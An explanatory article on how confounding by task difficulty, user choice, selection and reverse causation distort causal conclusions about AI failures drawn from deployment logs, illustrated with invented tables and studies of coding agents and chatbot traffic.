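# Confounding and selection bias in estimating the causes of AI failures from deployment logs

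## Deployment logs, failure rates and causal effects

A deployment log records an AI system's real use: the requests people sent, the settings in force, the responses, and sometimes a label marking a response as failed. These logs seem to offer an easy way to learn why a system fails. An analyst can compare failure rates with and without some condition and interpret the difference as the effect of that condition. A condition here is any recorded circumstance of a request, such as input length, domain, tool use or reasoning effort.

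That reading is often wrong, for two main reasons. Confounding occurs when something else, such as task difficulty, affects both the condition and the chance of failure. Selection bias occurs when the condition and the outcome, or their causes, influence which tasks, users or failures the log records. Epidemiologists and economists have worked on both problems for decades, because they too rely on non-experimental records. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that developers of large language models (LLMs) need the same methods. These developers' logs reflect earlier configurations and deployment policies, so a performance gap between configurations may come from how requests were routed to each one.

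### What one row holds

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard from an open-source project for monitoring software, defines one record for each call to a model. Each record has a start and end time. It can also include the model requested, the model that answered, settings such as temperature (which controls randomness in word choice), the number of input and output tokens (word fragments), the reason the model stopped, and an identifier that links calls in the same conversation. Message text and tool definitions are optional because the text is likely to contain personal information and the definitions can be large.

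The outcome is harder to get. The standard has an error field, but it records technical errors such as a timeout or a server fault, and it stays empty when a model gives a fluent wrong answer. OpenTelemetry has defined separate fields for judgements of quality, with values such as correct, incorrect, pass and fail. Such a value is a failure label, whether a user, a test, a human reviewer or another model set it. None of the fields listed for a model call identifies the user or records task difficulty, which here means how likely a given system is to fail at the task itself with the condition held fixed.

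An agent works through many steps and uses tools, so there is more to compress into each row of data. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the log of a benchmark run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs, which then go to a grader, such as unit tests or an LLM judge. The loop may take a few calls or thousands of steps. The analyst must therefore decide whether a row is a call, a conversation or a whole session, and this choice affects what can count as a condition.

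In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) uses one row per conversation to study whether users give up after a model refuses a request. The condition is a refusal in the first response, the outcome is whether the user writes again after that response, and the remaining columns describe the content and riskiness of the opening prompt.

The available columns also differ between Kireyev's two sources. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, records the sampling settings of every message. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, has no user identifier. Its users could adjust the temperature with a slider, but the dataset does not include the values they chose.

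### What a regression of failures estimates

Suppose each row has a failure label (1 for failure, 0 for success) and a column for input length (1 for long, 0 for short). In a linear regression of the label on that column, the coefficient is the failure rate of long inputs minus that of short ones. Logistic regression makes the same comparison in log-odds. If the analyst adds columns for domain or model, the length coefficient compares long and short requests with the same values in those columns, to the extent that the equation's assumed form fits the data.

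Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) ran a regression of this type on benchmark results in *Too long; didn't solve*. They gave 607 original mathematics problems to five models, five times each, and regressed the share of failed attempts on the logarithm of the prompt's word count, with a separate baseline and slope for each model. The coefficient was 0.118 (standard error 0.037). If the logarithm is the natural one, a prompt twice as long is associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher.

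The paper calls this association descriptive rather than causal, and another of its results shows why. The length of the reference solution also predicted failure, with a coefficient of 0.137, but it cannot have caused failure because the models never saw the solution. It is a proxy for how much reasoning a problem demands, and prompt length may be one too. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) similarly compares longer and shorter tasks within the same task family, using 120 interactive tasks and eight models. Models again succeeded less often on longer tasks, but here too the paper does not conclude that length causes failure, since two tasks from one family can differ in much besides length.

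### Prediction and cause

An operator can use the failure rate on long inputs in present traffic to predict failures and decide which responses a person should check. This prediction stays useful as long as future traffic resembles past traffic. The causal effect of input length, which is how much the failure rate would change if the same inputs were shorter, matters to anyone deciding whether to build a tool that trims inputs.

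Changing a variable that predicts failure well may not reduce failures. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects transcripts and participants' own reports of how their conversations went, found a reported failure rate of 30.0% for conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% for those with a single exchange. Follow-ups are a reasonable warning sign, but people often write again because the first answer was poor, so blocking second messages would not in itself improve a chatbot's answers.

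A predictor can score well using task difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks from the Django web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts themselves and assigns each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.900. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn failure has a higher risk score than a randomly drawn success, with ties counting as half. Of the 100 pairs of a failure and a success, 81 are in the right order, one is in the wrong order and 18 are ties. All 18 ties are pairs from the same task, so the predictor is no better than chance at identifying which attempts at a given task will fail. On a larger collection, such a predictor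 reached 0.945. Any condition that accompanies hard tasks can predict failure in this way, whether or not changing it would reduce failures.

The difference between failure rates and causal effects matters if AI engineers borrow from human reliability analysis, which nuclear engineers use to estimate operator error. It multiplies a base error rate by performance-shaping factors such as stress or poor training. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace the numbers in one such method. In its 1995 version, an operator diagnosing a fault has a base error rate of 0.01; poor procedures multiply it by 5 and poor crew dynamics by 10, giving 0.5. The multipliers came from an older method's tables and from expert judgement, and Boring and Blackman warn that the factors may not multiply or act separately. For a firmer basis, Kim,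 Park and colleagues (2015), in *A statistical approach to estimating effects of performance shaping factors*, used logistic regression, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the quantitative relation between PSFs and HEPs from full-scope simulator data*, used records from control-room simulators. An AI version would need multipliers that measure causal effects. If the factor for long inputs includes the extra difficulty of the tasks that come with them, shortening the inputs will reduce failures by less than the factor implies, and adding a separate factor for difficulty will count the same failures twice.

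### Two outcomes for every request

The causal question is whether the same request would have a different outcome with a long input than with a short one. Let Y(long) be 1 if the request would fail with a long input and 0 if it would succeed, and define Y(short) the same way for a short input. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of length on the request is Y(long) − Y(short), which is 1 if length causes a failure, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if the extra text prevents a failure. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, starts with individual effects like this one and then moves to averages.

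The average effect is E[Y(long) − Y(short)], where E is the mean over the target population, the set of requests for which the effect is wanted. The analyst must specify this population as part of the question. For example, Kireyev averages the effect of a refusal over the conversations that the model refused, so the result applies to those conversations. The analyst must also define "shorter", because deleting an irrelevant attachment and cutting the input off at a fixed limit could give quite different values of Y(short).

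Each request in a log arrived either long or short, so the log never contains the outcome it would have had at the other length. *Introduction to causal inference*, a set of online notes, follows a 1986 paper by Holland in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The regression therefore has to compare E[Y | long] with E[Y | short], the average outcomes of two different groups of requests. More rows make that comparison more precise but don't bring it closer to the average effect.

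Engineers can partly get around this problem with AI systems by rerunning a stored prompt under another setting. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses such replays to generate the response that a different model would have given. A replay is faithful only if the stored input includes everything that influenced the model, and the method covers single responses, not long exchanges in which the user reacts and the model adapts. A replay also does not show how the original user would have judged the new response, so Jin and Syrgkanis rely on a small randomised experiment for that.

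Randomisation solves the problem for averages, though not for single requests. In UC Davis' *Chapter 2*, teaching material that follows Hernán and Robins, Zeus tosses a fair coin for each of 20 family members to decide who gets a heart transplant, so the choice is unrelated to how ill anyone is. Likewise, if a coin decides whether a request goes to the model in full or in shortened form, the result is unrelated to task difficulty, user habits or anything else that affects failure, recorded or not. The two groups are then exchangeable, meaning that the requests sent in full would, on average, have failed as often as the shortened ones if they too had been shortened. The difference between the observed failure rates is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

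Randomisation balances the groups only on average, so chance can still make them uneven in a small experiment, which is why experimenters report a margin of error. Randomisation also does not correct faulty failure labels, and an effect measured on one population of requests may not hold in another.

### Causal diagrams

When the condition was not randomly assigned, an analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the log was produced. Causal diagrams record that knowledge. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and the direction of the arrows determines which variables the analyst should adjust for (hold constant when comparing failure rates).

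Take a router, a component that decides which model handles each request, and suppose that it sends harder requests to a larger model. Difficulty then affects both the choice of model and the chance of failure:

model ← difficulty → failure

Request difficulty is a confounder because it is a common cause of both the choice of model and failure. As Frauen and colleagues note, a plain comparison can make the larger model look worse simply because it received harder work. Adjusting for difficulty means comparing the models on equally difficult requests, which requires a record of difficulty. In Jin and Syrgkanis's diagram, the common cause is a hidden state of the user. For example, a reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its output more favourably. Randomly assigning the model removes the arrow from the user's state to the choice of model, even if the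 user's taste is unrecorded.

An intermediate step looks different:

retrieval setting → retrieved documents → failure

Many systems look up documents before they answer, and changing the retrieval setting affects failure largely by changing which documents the model receives. An analyst who compares only requests with identical documents excludes this part of the effect. To estimate the setting's total effect, the analyst should not control for which documents were retrieved.

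In the remaining shape, a common effect, the arrows meet:

input length → human rating ← difficulty

Frauen and colleagues mention that annotators may be less likely to rate especially difficult or long examples. Even if length and difficulty are unrelated across all requests, they can be related among the rated examples, because a long example that someone rated is more likely to have been easy. Length will then look less harmful than it is. Whether an example is rated is a common effect of length and difficulty, and the analyst should not adjust for a common effect. Restricting the data to rated examples is a form of adjustment, but it can be hard to avoid when only those examples have a failure label.

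A variable's role in these diagrams depends on the question. Prompt length is the condition when the question is whether length causes failure. Cabrera and colleagues suggest treating it as a possible confounder when interpreting benchmark scores as a measure of mathematical ability, because apparent differences in ability may partly reflect how the problems are built.

### An invented log of 10,000 requests

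The log below is invented. It has a column for task difficulty, which real logs lack, and every failure in it is labeled correctly. "Shorter" means the same task with unnecessary text removed.

| Input length | Task difficulty | Requests | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | Easy | 7,200 | 2% | 144 |
| Short | Hard | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Long | Easy | 800 | 3% | 24 |
| Long | Hard | 1,200 | 30% | 360 |

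Long inputs multiply the failure rate by 1.5 at both levels of difficulty, from 2% to 3% for easy requests and from 20% to 30% for hard ones. In this invented log, those ratios are true effects because long and short requests of the same difficulty don't differ in anything else that affects failure. If the 1,200 hard requests with long inputs had been short, 240 would have failed instead of 360. If the 800 easy requests with long inputs had been short, 16 would have failed instead of 24.

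The effect is 1 percentage point for easy tasks and 10 percentage points for hard ones, so the average difference depends on the share of hard tasks in the target population. The ratio of failure rates is 1.5 for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

Difficulty is also a common cause here. Of the 2,000 hard tasks, 1,200 had long inputs, compared with 800 of the 8,000 easy ones. A crude estimate, which compares all long inputs with all short ones, would therefore mix the effect of length with that of difficulty. If a fair coin had set the length of each input, each group would have had about 1,000 hard tasks and 4,000 easy ones.

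## How task difficulty and user choice distort comparisons

Without a column for difficulty, an analyst of the invented log can only compare raw failure rates by input length. Of the 8,000 requests with short inputs, 304 failed (3.8%), and of the 2,000 with long inputs, 384 failed (19.2%). Long inputs appear to fail about 5.1 times as often, although length itself multiplies the failure rate by only 1.5.

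The rest of the ratio comes from the mix of tasks. Of the requests with long inputs, 60% are hard, compared with 10% of those with short inputs. If all 2,000 long inputs had been short, 256 of those requests (12.8%) would still have failed, which is 3.4 times the failure rate of the requests that really were short. The effect of length multiplies the 12.8% by 1.5, giving 19.2%.

In the notation of potential outcomes, the crude difference of 15.4 percentage points has two parts:

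E[Y | long] − E[Y | short] = (E[Y(long) | long] − E[Y(short) | long]) + (E[Y(short) | long] − E[Y(short) | short])

The first bracket, 6.4 points, is the effect of length on the requests that had long inputs. The second, 9.0 points, is confounding, the gap that would remain if every input were short. It equals the difference in the share of hard tasks (50 points) times the extra failure rate of hard tasks when inputs are short (18 points). A trimming tool would cut the failure rate of long requests from 19.2% to 12.8%, but an engineer who trusted the crude comparison would expect it to fall to 3.8%.

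### Input length and domain

In real logs, input length depends heavily on the user's task. *State of AI* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Programming prompts there routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens and averaged three to four times the length of general prompts.

Programming also seems harder than much of what people ask for. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and used Claude to judge whether each one succeeded. The success rate was 61% for developing and debugging software and 78% for managing everyday life. If long inputs come mostly from programmers, comparing them with short inputs partly compares software work with easier tasks. The figures on length and success come from different platforms, so they make this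 distortion likely but don't measure it in any one log.

The mix of tasks also varies between services. In the production traffic that *FineServe* (2026) describes, nearly half of the requests were scientific, and programming was one of the less frequent categories. On OpenRouter, role-play and programming together made up most of the tokens that open-source models processed. Two operators could therefore get quite different crude estimates of the effect of input length, even if the true effect were the same on both systems.

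Input length can also vary with the model and the date. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.5 received longer inputs and gave shorter outputs than the other models the paper highlighted, a pattern that fits coding and agent work. DeepSeek V3.2, which people used more for chat and role-play, was closer to the overall distribution. On OpenRouter, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years. In a log that pools those years, long prompts come disproportionately from the later months, when newer models were answering. If newer models fail less often, this makes long inputs look safer than they are, which counteracts the distortion from task difficulty.

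When the condition being compared is the domain, the causal question is unclear, because a debugging request can't become a recipe request and remain the same task. The 17-point gap on Claude.ai therefore shows where failures occur, and nobody could remove it by changing a setting. Standards of success may also differ between domains. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by AI agents. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of the documentation pull requests and 66.1% of those for new features. Documentation may be easier to write, but Pinna and colleagues point out that reviewers may also be less strict about it.

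### Tool use as a response to difficulty

Doctors give drugs to people who are ill, so patients who take a drug often do worse than people who don't, even if the drug helps. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers on drug effects, calls this confounding by indication, because the reason for prescribing, such as the severity of a disease, is associated with the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin. Doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can seem to cause heart attacks. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, used simulations to study this bias in intensive care, where clinicians treat sicker patients differently and a treatment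 can wrongly look ineffective or harmful.

A language model may likewise search the web or run code because it can't answer a question directly. Suppose the invented log had the same mix of tasks but recorded searches instead of long inputs, and the model searched on 1,200 of the 2,000 hard tasks and 800 of the 8,000 easy ones. Suppose searching also halved the failure rate, from 20% to 10% on hard tasks and from 2% to 1% on easy ones. Requests with a search would then fail 6.4% of the time and requests without one 3.8%. An engineer who concluded that searching causes failures and switched the tool off would double the failures among the 2,000 requests that had used it, from 128 to 256.

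Tool use follows task difficulty more closely in some systems than in others. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 18 environments with easy, medium and hard tasks, and checked the levels by making models answer without tools. Models often called tools they didn't need. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, or about two per task. When a model calls tools this freely, a tool call is weak evidence that a task was hard, and the log may contain few requests without tool calls for comparison.

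Sun and colleagues also told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. For each call saved per task, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. The tasks were the same under both instructions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the loss. In a deployment log, the model decides when to call a tool. If it calls tools more often on hard tasks, tools could appear to cause failures even though they help most on those tasks.

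The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *CP-Agent* (2026) describes a competitive programming agent that averaged 5.5 tool calls on easy problems, 5.1 on medium ones and 3.3 on hard ones. Its tools refine candidate solutions, and on hard problems the agent often used up its budget before it had a candidate to refine. In this agent's log, the problems with few tool calls would include many of the hardest, so tools would look more helpful than they are.

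Task difficulty also seems to have distorted a comparison in a study of skills, which are stored instructions that an agent can look up. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews work by Cho and Park in which the agent succeeded more often on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it didn't. When Cho and Park reran the retrieval tasks with skills disabled, the agent succeeded more often than it had with skills enabled. The agent must therefore have retrieved skills mostly on tasks it was likely to solve anyway, and the reruns did show a substantial difference in difficulty between the two groups. The reruns don't perfectly isolate the effect of retrieval, because an agent may retrieve a skill after a run has started to go wrong.

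### Choice of model and effort

Users tend to choose more capable models for higher-paid work. Anthropic sells Claude in several classes, of which Opus is the most capable and uses the most tokens. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) examined a week of use in February. Paying users of Claude.ai chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones, against 51% overall. The gap was wider between individual occupations, where Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors'. For every extra $10 an hour that workers earn for a task, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points on the API, through which developers build Claude into their own software.

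This sorting would distort a comparison of raw failure rates. A hypothetical log might contain 1,000 tasks from software developers and 1,000 from tutors, with Opus handling 34% of the developers' tasks and 12% of the tutors'. If every model, including Opus, failed on 40% of the developers' tasks and 25% of the tutors' (invented rates), Opus would fail on 36.1% of its tasks and the other models on 31.4% of theirs, because nearly three quarters of the Opus tasks come from developers. Opus would look 4.7 points worse than equally good models. It would still look worse if it were 3 points better on both kinds of task.

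With the 55% and 45% shares for the broad domains, the same calculation gives a gap of only 1.5 points. Broad categories can therefore hide much of the sorting by users. If users also pick Opus for the harder tasks within a domain, comparing models within that domain will not remove the distortion.

However, wages are only a rough guide to difficulty. Anthropic's June report on the same index (2026) measured cost by the number of tokens in a conversation, and found that it generally rose with wages. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. The wage figures are good evidence that users sort tasks between models, but they don't measure how much harder the tasks sent to Opus are.

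Model use also varies by product. According to the June report, Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. A comparison of models that pooled all three products would largely compare coding sessions with chats. Effort settings varied less, at least by wage. Users turned on extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, in 34% of work conversations linked to the best-paid third of occupations and 31% of those linked to the worst-paid third.

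When a router chooses the model, its rules determine which tasks each model gets, and an operator who trains the next router on the resulting log can pass the distortion on to it. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) proposes a training method that accounts for this selection, and the method consistently beat strong alternatives on public routing benchmarks. Correcting for selection can therefore change which model a user gets, as well as how an analyst ranks the models.

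Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 77.9% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Task mixes differed between agents. For example, bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Devin led Codex on test-writing tasks, 64.7% to 59.6%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Codex led on bug fixes, 83.0% to 45.6%, a wider gap than the overall one, so an easier mix of tasks can't account for its whole lead.

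The dates each agent's record covered mattered more for some of the rankings. Devin's record covered 32 weeks, during which its acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80%, while the records for Codex and Copilot began months later. The gap between Codex and Devin was 16.3 points over the full records, but 11.9 points over the 11 weeks common to all five agents in the study. Copilot led Devin by 6.4 points over the full records, but both had an acceptance rate of 68.0% over those 11 weeks.

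### When pooled and within-group results disagree

Pooling can exaggerate an association, create one or reverse it. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) gives the names for these cases. In the amalgamation paradox, the pooled association is stronger or weaker than in every subgroup. In Yule's association paradox, it appears although the subgroups show none. In Simpson's paradox, its direction reverses. The invented log can produce all three if its mix of tasks stays fixed and only the true effect of the condition changes:

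| True effect of the condition | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it | Crude ratio | Result of pooling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Multiplies failures by 1.5 | 19.2% | 3.8% | 5.1 | Amalgamation paradox |
| None | 12.8% | 3.8% | 3.4 | Yule's association paradox |
| Halves failures | 6.4% | 3.8% | 1.7 | Simpson's paradox |

The mix alone multiplies the ratio by about 3.4 in every row, so any condition that cuts failures by less than about 70% will look harmful in this log.

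Appel and colleagues had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt. Countries with a higher average had lower rates of task success, but US states with a higher average had higher rates. They suggest that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks, which would be the same confounding as in the invented log.

The positive relationship across states was no longer statistically significant once Appel and colleagues controlled for income per person and eight other measures. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because nine controls leave little information in about 50 data points. Both results also compare averages of places, so they can't show whether a particular user would get better answers by writing more sophisticated prompts.

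In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, a study of African languages, Ogunade (2026) asked whether a small model's internal activity could predict when a larger model would do better. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, using 9,000 examples in 15 languages. One measure, effective rank, describes how many dimensions the small model's activity occupies. Its correlation with the change in correctness from using the larger model was +0.050 across all examples but −0.027 within languages.

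Both correlations are tiny, and the negative one was not significant after Ogunade corrected for testing many measures, so the sign reversal is a poor basis for claims about effective rank. Other results in the study show larger distortions. The correlation between another measure, angular dispersion, and the rise in the probability given to the right answer was +0.296 when languages were pooled but +0.061 within languages. About three quarters of the variation in angular dispersion lay between languages, so it mostly reflected which language an example was in. Pooling could also hide a relationship. The correlation between effective rank and the same outcome was −0.009 overall but −0.127 within languages.

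### What outsiders can recover from grouped data

Drawing conclusions about individual cases from differences between groups is called the ecological fallacy, which Ogunade traces to work by Robinson in 1950. Researchers outside AI companies are especially prone to this error because they often see only grouped data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams received only categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic's own analysts could use records of individual conversations, for instance to compare new and longtime users who had brought the same kind of task.

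Suppose the operator of the invented log published three tables: failure rates by length (3.8% for short tasks and 19.2% for long ones), failure rates by difficulty (2.1% for easy tasks and 26% for hard ones), and the number of easy and hard tasks at each length. These tables would not be enough to determine the effect of length. They fit the true log, in which length multiplies failures by 1.5 at both levels of difficulty. They fit equally well a log in which length raises the failure rate of easy tasks from 1.4% to 8%, but that of hard tasks only from 25% to 26.7%. Shortening a hard task would prevent more failures than shortening an easy one in the true log, but fewer in the other, so an outsider with only the tables couldn't tell which requests to shorten.

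| Input length | Task difficulty | Failures in the invented log | Failures in another log with the same three tables |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Short | Easy | 144 | 104 |
| Short | Hard | 160 | 200 |
| Long | Easy | 24 | 64 |
| Long | Hard | 360 | 320 |

Failure rates for each combination of length and difficulty would answer the question, but splitting the data this way creates smaller groups, which pose a greater privacy risk. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company withholds any category, or overlap between categories, with too few users, and that it plans to raise the minimum substantially. An outsider who also controls for domain, model and language will lose more of the data with each added variable.

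## Conditions that a failing task can itself change

Even without confounding by task difficulty, a comparison can mislead because of reverse causation, in which failure itself causes the condition being studied. Conversation turns, transcript length, tool calls, retries and user corrections all keep increasing while a task goes wrong. High counts will therefore tend to accompany failure in a log even if the extra turns and calls do no harm.

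Suppose users in the invented log of 10,000 requests write a follow-up message after 75% of the 688 failed responses and 25% of the 9,312 successful ones. The follow-up comes after the response, so it can't have made the response fail. Yet 516 of the 2,844 requests with a follow-up failed (18.1%), compared with 172 of the 7,156 without one (2.4%). An analyst who took this difference as the effect of follow-ups would conclude that they make failure 7.5 times as likely.

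Adjusting for difficulty would not fix this. Even among short, easy requests, the failure rate is 5.8% with a follow-up and 0.7% without, because failures cause follow-ups.

If the failure label covers a whole session, a condition can both cause failure and result from it. A failed attempt leads to a retry, and the retry leaves more wrong code in the transcript, which may mislead the model later.

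### Long runs and failed runs

Coding agents tend to run longer when they fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two sets of programming tasks and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), solved tasks took an average of 7.2 tool calls and unsolved ones 12.95.

Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so differences in difficulty could explain why failed runs use more tokens. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) avoids that problem by using a single software task. The median failed run consumed 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run consumed 81,510. But the runs used five models and seven scaffoldings (the software that connects a model to its tools), and some combinations may both use more tokens than necessary and fail more often.

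Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tried to separate the influence of the task from that of the agent. They collected 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Nearly every agent had attempted every task, so they could make the comparison in two ways:

| What stays the same | What varies | Result |
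|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tasks | Failed runs are 14% to 112% longer, for all 19 agents |
| Task | Agents | Failed runs are 10% shorter (39.6 steps against 44.0) |

The second comparison covers the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs were longer on 263 of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that task difficulty confounds the usual link between length and failure, but differences between agents confound this reversed result. The agents that succeed on a task tend to be the stronger ones, and in this collection stronger agents spent more of their steps running tests and waited longer before their first edit. Successful runs may therefore be longer because careful agents take more steps. Each agent ran each task only once, so the analysis can't hold both agent and task constant.

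Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, held both the agent and the task constant. They ran one agent framework with eight models on the same benchmark, four times per problem, and ranked each set of four runs by token cost. The most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Length was thus only weakly related to the outcome when the agent and task were fixed, which suggests that much of the raw gap comes from the mix of tasks and agents. The flat average could also hide two opposing patterns, because some long runs include extra testing that helps while others repeat work without progress. Bai and colleagues did find that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files in expensive runs.

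*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* examined 35 successive releases of agent software. Token use rose over these releases, but the share of solved tasks stayed flat, with a correlation of about −0.02 between the two. If long runs caused failures, the later releases should have solved fewer tasks. But each release changed many things at once, so an improvement elsewhere could have cancelled out the harm.

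### Tool calls made and tool calls needed

Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) warn against using the number of tool calls as a substitute for task difficulty, which an analyst without a measure of difficulty might do on the theory that complex tasks need more calls. In *EmailBench*, their benchmark of 206 email and office tasks, they note that the number of calls an agent made is not known to be the minimum the task requires.

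One of their tasks asks the agent to create three folders and sort messages into them in a set order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 29 calls without finishing. It sorted some of the messages, then went back to listing them, created the same three folders again and kept searching until it had used all 15 of its permitted iterations. Most of the calls in a log of this run would reflect how it went wrong.

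The test environment may have contributed too. Its message listings did not update after the agent moved a message, so an agent that checked its work would have seen no progress. A fault like that can cause both the extra calls and the failure.

The direction of the association also depends on how a system fails:

| Model | Average calls when it passed | Average calls when it failed |
|---|---:|---:|
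| o3 | 4.63 | 7.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.28 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.02 | 1.52 |

GPT-5 made no tool calls in 71 of its 163 failures. Excluding those raises its average to about 2.7 calls per failure, close to its average for passes. Tool calls look helpful when an agent gives up early on tasks it fails, and harmful when it keeps trying.

### Measuring conditions when the request arrives

The practical rule is to measure each condition as it stood when the request arrived. The analyst can use the length of the prompt, the tools available, the effort setting and the user's history up to that point, because a failure that hasn't happened yet can't change them. The number of tools called and the final length of the transcript don't qualify, because a failing task can change both.

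The drawback of the rule is that it changes the question being studied. In the version of the invented log where the model decides when to search the web, it searches on 2,000 of the 10,000 requests and thereby halves their failure rate from 12.8% to 6.4%. An analyst who follows the rule can study only the effect of making search available. Making it available on all 10,000 requests cuts the overall failure rate from 5.6% to 4.3%, a drop of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points on the requests where the model searched. The smaller effect is the right one for an operator deciding whether to offer search, but it is much less useful to an engineer deciding whether the model should search more often.

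Questions about the run itself, such as whether a limit on retries would help, also cannot be answered this way. A compromise is to measure behaviour at a fixed early point in the run. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at the first ten steps of each run and found that agents which began editing sooner solved fewer tasks. Reverse causation is less likely with early behaviour than with total run length, though a run can go wrong within ten steps. The comparison is also confounded because the agents were built on models of very different ability.

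### Adjusting for an intermediate step

Controlling for events that happen during a run can also hide a real cause of failure. Suppose long inputs cause failures only by making the first tool call more likely to return an error. Also suppose that this call returns an error for 10% of short inputs and 40% of long ones, and that the task then fails 20% of the time after an error and 2% of the time otherwise. Tasks with short inputs fail 3.8% of the time and those with long inputs 9.2%. But if the analyst compares only requests with the same error status, the difference disappears and length seems harmless, because its whole effect passed through the error.

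An analyst may want to exclude the path through an intermediate step, for example to find out whether long inputs would still cause failures if engineers fixed a faulty tool. Adjusting for that step can still add bias if the step and the failure share a cause.

Suppose the invented log keeps its original failure rates, but a fair coin sets the length of each input, so that each length has 4,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. Suppose also that the first tool call returns an error on 80% of hard tasks at either length, on 40% of easy tasks with long inputs, and on 10% of easy tasks with short inputs. The error does not affect whether a task fails.

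| First tool call | Failure rate, short inputs | Failure rate, long inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error | 14.0% (168 of 1,200) | 12.0% (288 of 2,400) |
| No error | 2.9% (112 of 3,800) | 5.1% (132 of 2,600) |
| All requests | 5.6% (280 of 5,000) | 8.4% (420 of 5,000) |

The bottom row correctly shows that long inputs add 2.8 points, because a coin flip determined the input length. Among requests with an error, though, long inputs look safer than short ones. Many long inputs produce errors even on easy tasks, so hard tasks make up only one third of the long inputs with an error, compared with two thirds of the short ones. Adjusting for errors, by averaging the effects among requests with and without an error in proportion to group size, therefore gives an incorrect estimate of 0.6 points.

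### User expertise in Claude Code

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study depends on variables that Claude extracted from the transcripts of finished sessions. For each session, Claude rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert and judged whether the user had achieved the goal. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's explicit confirmation.

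Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices reached at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the other users. Experts may choose different work from novices, so Hitzig and colleagues compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation (software-related or not). They say this only partly addresses the concern that something other than expertise causes the result.

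The expertise rating is the weak point because everything Claude based it on can depend on how the session went: how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The same instructions may look precise in hindsight if the plan works and vague if it fails, which would exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Corrections could have the opposite effect. Users have more to correct when Claude makes mistakes, so a session that goes badly can raise the user's rating and make expertise look less useful than it is.

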